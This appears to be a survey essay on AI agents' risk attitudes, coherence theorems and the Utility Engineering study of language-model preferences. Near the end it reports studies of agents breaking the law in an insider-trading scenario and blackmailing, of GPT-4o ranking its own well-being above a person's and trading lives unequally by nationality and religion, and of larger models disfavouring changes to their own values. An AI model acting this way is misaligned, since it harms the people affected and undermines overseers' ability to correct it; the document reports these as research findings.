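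Thoma's other case is a self-driving car approaching a stumbling pedestrian. The car has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of hitting a car behind it and killing two people if it changes lanes. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Across 100,000 such cases, staying would kill about 300 people and changing about 200.

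Thoma finds serious problems whether users set their own machine's attitude to risk or designers impose risk neutrality. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so giving users the choice respects their differences, and it seems fair if we hold them responsible for what the machine does. But letting them choose will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. If designers impose neutrality, governments and companies gain control over decisions that individuals used to make, and users have to accept choices they would have rejected. We can't treat this as a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from a common rule, because the risks in her examples are independent. A cautious user therefore has no reason of her own to want the designer's rule.

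But the people at risk may have such a reason. Someone who knows only that she will be one of the four accident victims has a 25% chance of rescue under the cautious rule and a 37.5% chance under the bold one. This supports the designer's perspective for rescue centers and cars, where one policy protects many people, any of whom could be the victim. The argument doesn't extend to an assistant that manages one person's savings. If the assistant takes the same gamble for thousands of clients, the average client may gain, but the others' gains don't help a client who loses her pension.

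### Fitting agents to their users

The natural proposal is that such an assistant should copy its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, accept that this is intuitive but think it is unclear whether it is right. The answer depends partly on what the attitudes are for, the user's relationship with the system, and how well the system performs.

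Developers can already adjust a model's attitude to risk. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared changing the prompt, giving the model examples in the prompt, and further training, and found that further training had the most stable effect. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found that they could train a model toward a target attitude. They gave twelve models an investment task, and all twelve were cautious, though to different degrees. The models rejected options that were clearly worse than another, but they violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not change the relative odds of choosing the others. This condition is different from the independence axiom. The models' preferences also shifted with the prompt, so a user who relies on a model's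 default caution may get more or less of it depending on how she words her request.

The models' default risk attitudes are also a poor fit for many users, such as bold investors and very cautious patients. According to *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), human attitudes run from extreme caution to boldness, while the models it compares cluster near the human average.

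To correct this, an assistant has to find out what kind of caution its user has, and ordinary choices may not reveal it. Alice and Bob both took $50 over a coin toss between $0 and $100. If the assistant offered each of them $100 or a coin toss between $50 and $150, Alice would hardly care which she got, since either would cover her bus ticket. Bob would still prefer the certain $100, because with r(p) = p² the toss is worth only $75 to him. An assistant that fits an expected utility function to the original choice would treat Bob as if he had Alice's needs.

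The answer to even a well-chosen question shows only part of a person's risk function. With r(p) = p², Rhoda makes the common choices in Allais's gambles and at the rescue center, but she would change lanes in Thoma's driving case, because her weighted loss is 1 − 0.997², or about 0.006, if she stays and 2 × (1 − 0.999²), or about 0.004, if she changes lanes. To match drivers who stay, r would have to rise more steeply near p = 1.

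Thoma suggests that when designers don't know a user's attitude to risk, one attractive principle is to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. That seems right for a single irreversible risk, such as a dangerous operation. It is less attractive for retirement savings, where an assistant that always avoids possible losses could keep a young worker's money in cash for forty years.

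## What a utility function predicts, and what tests on language models show

Redescribing Allais's prizes can make Rhoda's choices fit a utility function, but the resulting numbers no longer mean much. Redescribing outcomes this freely can make any behavior fit a utility function.

### Every behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives a simple recipe. Take any rule that determines what an agent does after each possible history h, and define the utility of an action a as

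U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step. Any other way of behaving scores less, so the agent maximizes U perfectly.

The recipe works even for a robot whose arm twitches at random. Suppose a random number generator drives the arm, which twitches left on an even digit and right on an odd one. If the first digits are 4, 7, 1 and 8, the arm goes left, right, right, left. We count the digits as part of the history and award a point for every twitch that matches its digit, so the robot scores 4 out of 4. A robot that always twitched left would score 2, and one that used its arm for useful tasks would score about 0. The recipe also works for a rock if we award a point for every second it lies still.

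These functions predict nothing, because we had to know how the robot and the rock behave before we could write the functions down. Consequentializing also adds features to outcomes until the verdicts match those of a moral theory, but the theory at least determines which features to add.

The twitching robot is perfectly coherent but pursues no goal in the world. Yudkowsky expects agents much smarter than people to look coherent to people, and Shah was disputing some readers' conclusion that any such agent must pursue goals in the world, and would be dangerous if a goal were slightly wrong. Shah left open whether people will build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

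Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but said it misses a connection, because an agent worth modeling as an expected utility maximizer will seem goal-directed. For a chess program, "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts thousands of moves we haven't seen, whereas the robot's utility function is no shorter than a description of the robot. Katja Grace (2021) also argues against Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, though she accepts that coherence by itself excludes no behavior.

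### States, histories and resources

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo traced the problem to what counts as an outcome. In his example, which resembles Omohundro's, an agent pays $50 for each leg of a circular trip and ends up back in San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at one moment, the agent has paid $150 to be back where it started, but if they are whole histories, it may prefer a history that includes the round trip. No coherence theorem specifies which kind of outcome to use.

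If utility depends only on states of the world, the theory rules out some behavior, but it also excludes some ordinary goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world can't show whether she succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Ngo thinks that deontologists and virtue ethicists also care more about histories than about states, and that almost everyone sometimes reasons this way.

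Even with this restriction, we can call the traveler's choices inconsistent only if we decide that some differences between states don't matter. The traveler returns to San Francisco slightly older and with new memories, so it never returns to exactly the same state. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behavior, and that it is better to ask how goal-directed an agent is, which is openly a matter of judgment. He later wrote that he no longer trusted his two definitions, though he stood by the broad argument.

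A weaker restriction is to assume only that the traveler would rather have $50 than not, wherever it ends up and however it got there, and that it doesn't otherwise care about its route. Then the round trip is a waste. This is plausible for resources such as money, energy and time, which help with almost any goal, but it is still an assumption about what the agent wants.

Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that training justifies assuming a system has no preference for circular trips. A training environment that scores a system on its later results will penalize such trips, so a preference for them is unlikely to survive. This is a good reply for systems trained that way, but it relies on facts about training that the theorems don't provide.

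Both of Ngo's definitions assign numbers to complete descriptions of the world, either at one moment or over all time. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an alignment community post that stays close to Bayesian expected utility theory, rejects this picture, which it calls "reductive utility". On the reductive view, a rational agent has a function that computes a number from a full physical description of the universe. Suppose an agent values a history at 1 if someone ever presses a certain button and at 0 otherwise. If nobody has pressed it after a million years, no calculation on the history so far can show which value the full history will have. The agent can still estimate how likely a press is and prefer plans that make it likelier.

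The post therefore starts from the value of events, as Jeffrey did, and doesn't require these values to come from a function on complete worlds. This allows goals like the thousand-year book, and agents too small to represent a whole universe. This approach doesn't solve Shah's problem, because an agent can also value the event of twitching.

### Wentworth's theorem

John Wentworth answers the charge of emptiness by fixing in advance what the utility function is about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), an agent moves from state to state, always knows where it is and what each move will do, and gets all its utility from the state it ends in. Under the theorem, some ways of behaving can't be optimal for any utility function over the final states, except one that values them all equally.

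Suppose a robot can move freely between a kitchen, a hall and a study, but always stays where it starts. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there rather than going to the study, so any utility function over final locations that fits its behavior must give the kitchen at least as much utility as the study. If it starts in the study, the reverse follows. The same reasoning applies to the hall, so all three rooms must have equal utility. By contrast, a robot that always goes to the charger in the hall fits a function that gives the hall 1 and the other rooms 0.

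In general, an agent's choices are inconsistent if it could reach either of two final states and picks one from some starting points and the other from others. A utility function that fits these choices exactly must give both states the same value. If a chain of such ties connects all the final states, only the uniform function fits the agent exactly.

The proof needs no trader or money pump, and Wentworth says it extends easily to agents that are only approximately optimal. But it requires that the agent get no reward along the way, since otherwise Shah's recipe would work again. Wentworth concludes that coherence is a nontrivial requirement when an agent's choices aim at something far in the future. The theorem's main limit is that it involves no uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent isn't sure which state it is in.

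A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that the theorem assumes most of what coherence arguments are supposed to prove, because it starts from an agent with utilities over outcomes. This seems right, since the theorem can show that an agent isn't pursuing a distant goal but gives no reason to expect that an agent has one. Applying the theorem also requires observing the agent from several starting points, because a robot that stays still in a single run might just like kitchens.

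An agent can also fail the test and still have sensible preferences. Suppose Sartre's student has one decision left and keeps what he has unless he can get something he prefers. If he holds the better post, he doesn't exchange it for home. If he is at home, he turns down both posts. If he holds the ordinary post and can exchange it only for home, he keeps it. A utility function fits these choices only if it gives all three outcomes the same value, but he prefers the better post to the ordinary one.

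His policy does have a drawback, but only if we judge it before he knows where he will start. If the three starting points are equally likely, his final outcome averages 6.33 on both the mother-first and the war-first function. If he instead moved from home to the better post, and from the ordinary post to home, he would average 6.67 on both. Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract produced the same kind of gain.

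### Asking 23 models what they prefer

Language models make it practical to observe choices from many starting points, because researchers can put the same model in thousands of separate situations. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) did this with 23 models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a list of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. The test avoids Shah's problem because the list is fixed and each outcome appears in several comparisons, so a model's choices can contradict each other.

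Each prompt described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers ran each prompt ten times, swapped the order of the options, and treated the share of answers for an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it. They started with random pairs and then concentrated on pairs whose utilities looked close.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

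P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. The main difference from the Bradley–Terry model is that each outcome has its own spread.

Mazeika and colleagues used scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as their measure of how capable a model is.

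| Property | How they measured it | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Average confidence across both orders of the options | Higher |
| Transitivity | Probability that choices among three outcomes form a cycle | Lower, and under 1% in the largest |
| Fit to a utility function | Share of held-out choices the fitted utilities predict | Higher |
| Expected utility | Gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its outcomes | Smaller |
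| Instrumental value | Whether a situation's utility reflects what it is likely to lead to | Closer fit |
| Utility maximization | How often a free-form answer names the option with the highest utility | Higher, and over 60% in the largest |

The lotteries included some with stated odds and some without. In one without stated odds, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. To test for instrumental value, the researchers used 20 small scenarios in which some situations make a good result more likely than others do. The models' utilities fit these scenarios much less well when the researchers made the odds unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion. The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activations,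 more accurately for larger models.

### Are the preferences complete and transitive?

The measure of completeness is the weakest of these. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't decline to rank two outcomes, so the test can't detect a missing preference. Mazeika and colleagues use the model's confidence as a stand-in for completeness and acknowledge that confident answers could still be arbitrary.

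Less confident answers raise Wang's problem that choices don't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference. As evidence, they report that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better.

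But a model with a preferential gap could behave the same way, since a large enough improvement would also settle the choice for Sartre's student. Averaging would also help predict his choices, because 50% is a good forecast for an arbitrary answer whatever its cause. A small improvement would be a better test. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" at both $2,900 and $3,100, indifference would be a poor explanation.

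The fitted utilities can't settle the question, because the Thurstonian model can fit the student's survey answers, which no Bradley–Terry scores can. It fits them with mean utilities of 0 for staying, 0 for joining and 1.04 for the better post, and a spread of 1 for staying and 0.1 for each post. The model represents his conflict as an unusually variable utility for staying at home.

The low rate of cycles is stronger evidence. A model that compared three options in pairs and chose at random each time would produce a cycle 25% of the time. A model that gave the consistent answer to each comparison 90% of the time would still produce a cycle about 9% of the time. To get the rate down to 1%, a model would have to give the consistent answer about 99% of the time.

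There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three of the 500 outcomes, so a rate of 0.5% would still mean about 100,000 cycles, and an exploiter needs only one. Many of the comparisons are also easy, such as a kayak against an asteroid strike, although the method of choosing pairs favored closer comparisons. The seven models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* did choose intransitively.

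In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that cycles are unavoidable. A language model outputs probable words, which is different from choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose it assigns a 40% probability to "yes" when asked whether A is true, 40% when asked about B, and 80% when asked whether A or B is true. If it always gives the likelier answer, it answers "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B".

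Preferences can form a cycle in a similar way, as they did for the board that votes by majority. If a model gives a probability of one third to each of the three members' rankings, each preference in the board's cycle has a probability of two thirds. A model that always gives the likelier answer will then have the same cycle.

Goldstein assumes that the model is uncertain about which preference claims are correct, and that its probabilities reflect the meaning of the words. The argument mainly concerns separate prompts, since a model can consider its earlier answers within one conversation. Mazeika and colleagues used separate prompts, so their low rate suggests that the largest models are seldom uncertain enough for this to matter much. Goldstein also proposes using the weakness to take resources away from a hostile AI system by money-pumping it.

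The expected-utility result is harder to interpret. The test takes its scale from how variable a model's choices are, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale comes from choices among gambles. Because the scales differ, an agent could satisfy all four axioms and still fail the test, so passing it is informative. But a small average error doesn't rule out violations of independence. On a scale where $1 million is worth 1, the values Rhoda gives Allais's four gambles differ from their expected utilities by only 0.09 on average, even though she makes the choices that no utility function fits.

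### Does the wording change the answers?

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether superficial changes affect the utilities. They translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabeled the options and placed the question after long passages of code. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, left the correlation above 0.99.

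These results seem to conflict with those of Libert and colleagues, who found that rewording alone could drastically change what frontier models did. They report that paraphrasing a scenario about insider trading changed the rate at which an agent broke the law by up to 88.7 percentage points, and that changing only the temperature can shift the rate of violations by up to 48 points. They also cite Lynch and colleagues, who found that calling an agent "the AI system" instead of using its name had a larger effect on its tendency to blackmail than removing its conflicting goal did.

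Both findings can be correct. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes mostly reflects large differences, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid strike, so it can stay near 1 even if many close decisions flip. Libert and colleagues chose dilemmas in which both options are defensible. They also observed agents taking actions in a scenario, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to answer hypothetical questions with a single letter. A utility function may therefore describe a model's broad ranking well but predict its actions in hard cases poorly.

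### Consistency and values

Even if a model's preferences are consistent, we still have to ask why. The exploitation argument predicts that agents become coherent because incoherence wastes resources. But a model loses nothing by ranking kayaks and asteroid strikes inconsistently, so Bales's argument would predict the weakest pressure toward coherence in such rankings. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities also resemble each other more, and suggested that overlapping training data is responsible. If so, much of the consistency may come from learning to predict text. Some of it may come from reading comprehension, since a small model that misunderstands an option will contradict itself whatever it prefers.

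Consistency also tells us nothing about whether the preferences are good ones. To find out what the models valued, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

From these curves, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also found that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny these preferences if asked directly.

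These exchange rates depend on how strongly the utilities respond to the number of lives. Suppose a is 0.2 for two countries. Multiplying the number of lives by ten then adds only 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46 to the utility, so if b is 0.46 higher for the first country, one life there counts for as much as ten in the second. A tenfold rate could therefore reflect a strong preference between countries, a weak response to numbers, or both. The curve is also a strange view of the value of lives, since it implies that going from 10 lives to 100 matters no more than going from 1 to 10.

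Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their stronger preferences had reversed. This result resembles Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their utility functions, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

Another experiment changed the content of a model's preferences without greatly changing how closely it acted on them. The researchers trained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it hadn't trained on, while the share of its free-form answers that matched its highest-utility option fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. The assembly had six imaginary citizens per question, with profiles drawn from census data. A larger Llama model cast their votes, so the small model learned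 the preferences that another language model attributes to Americans.
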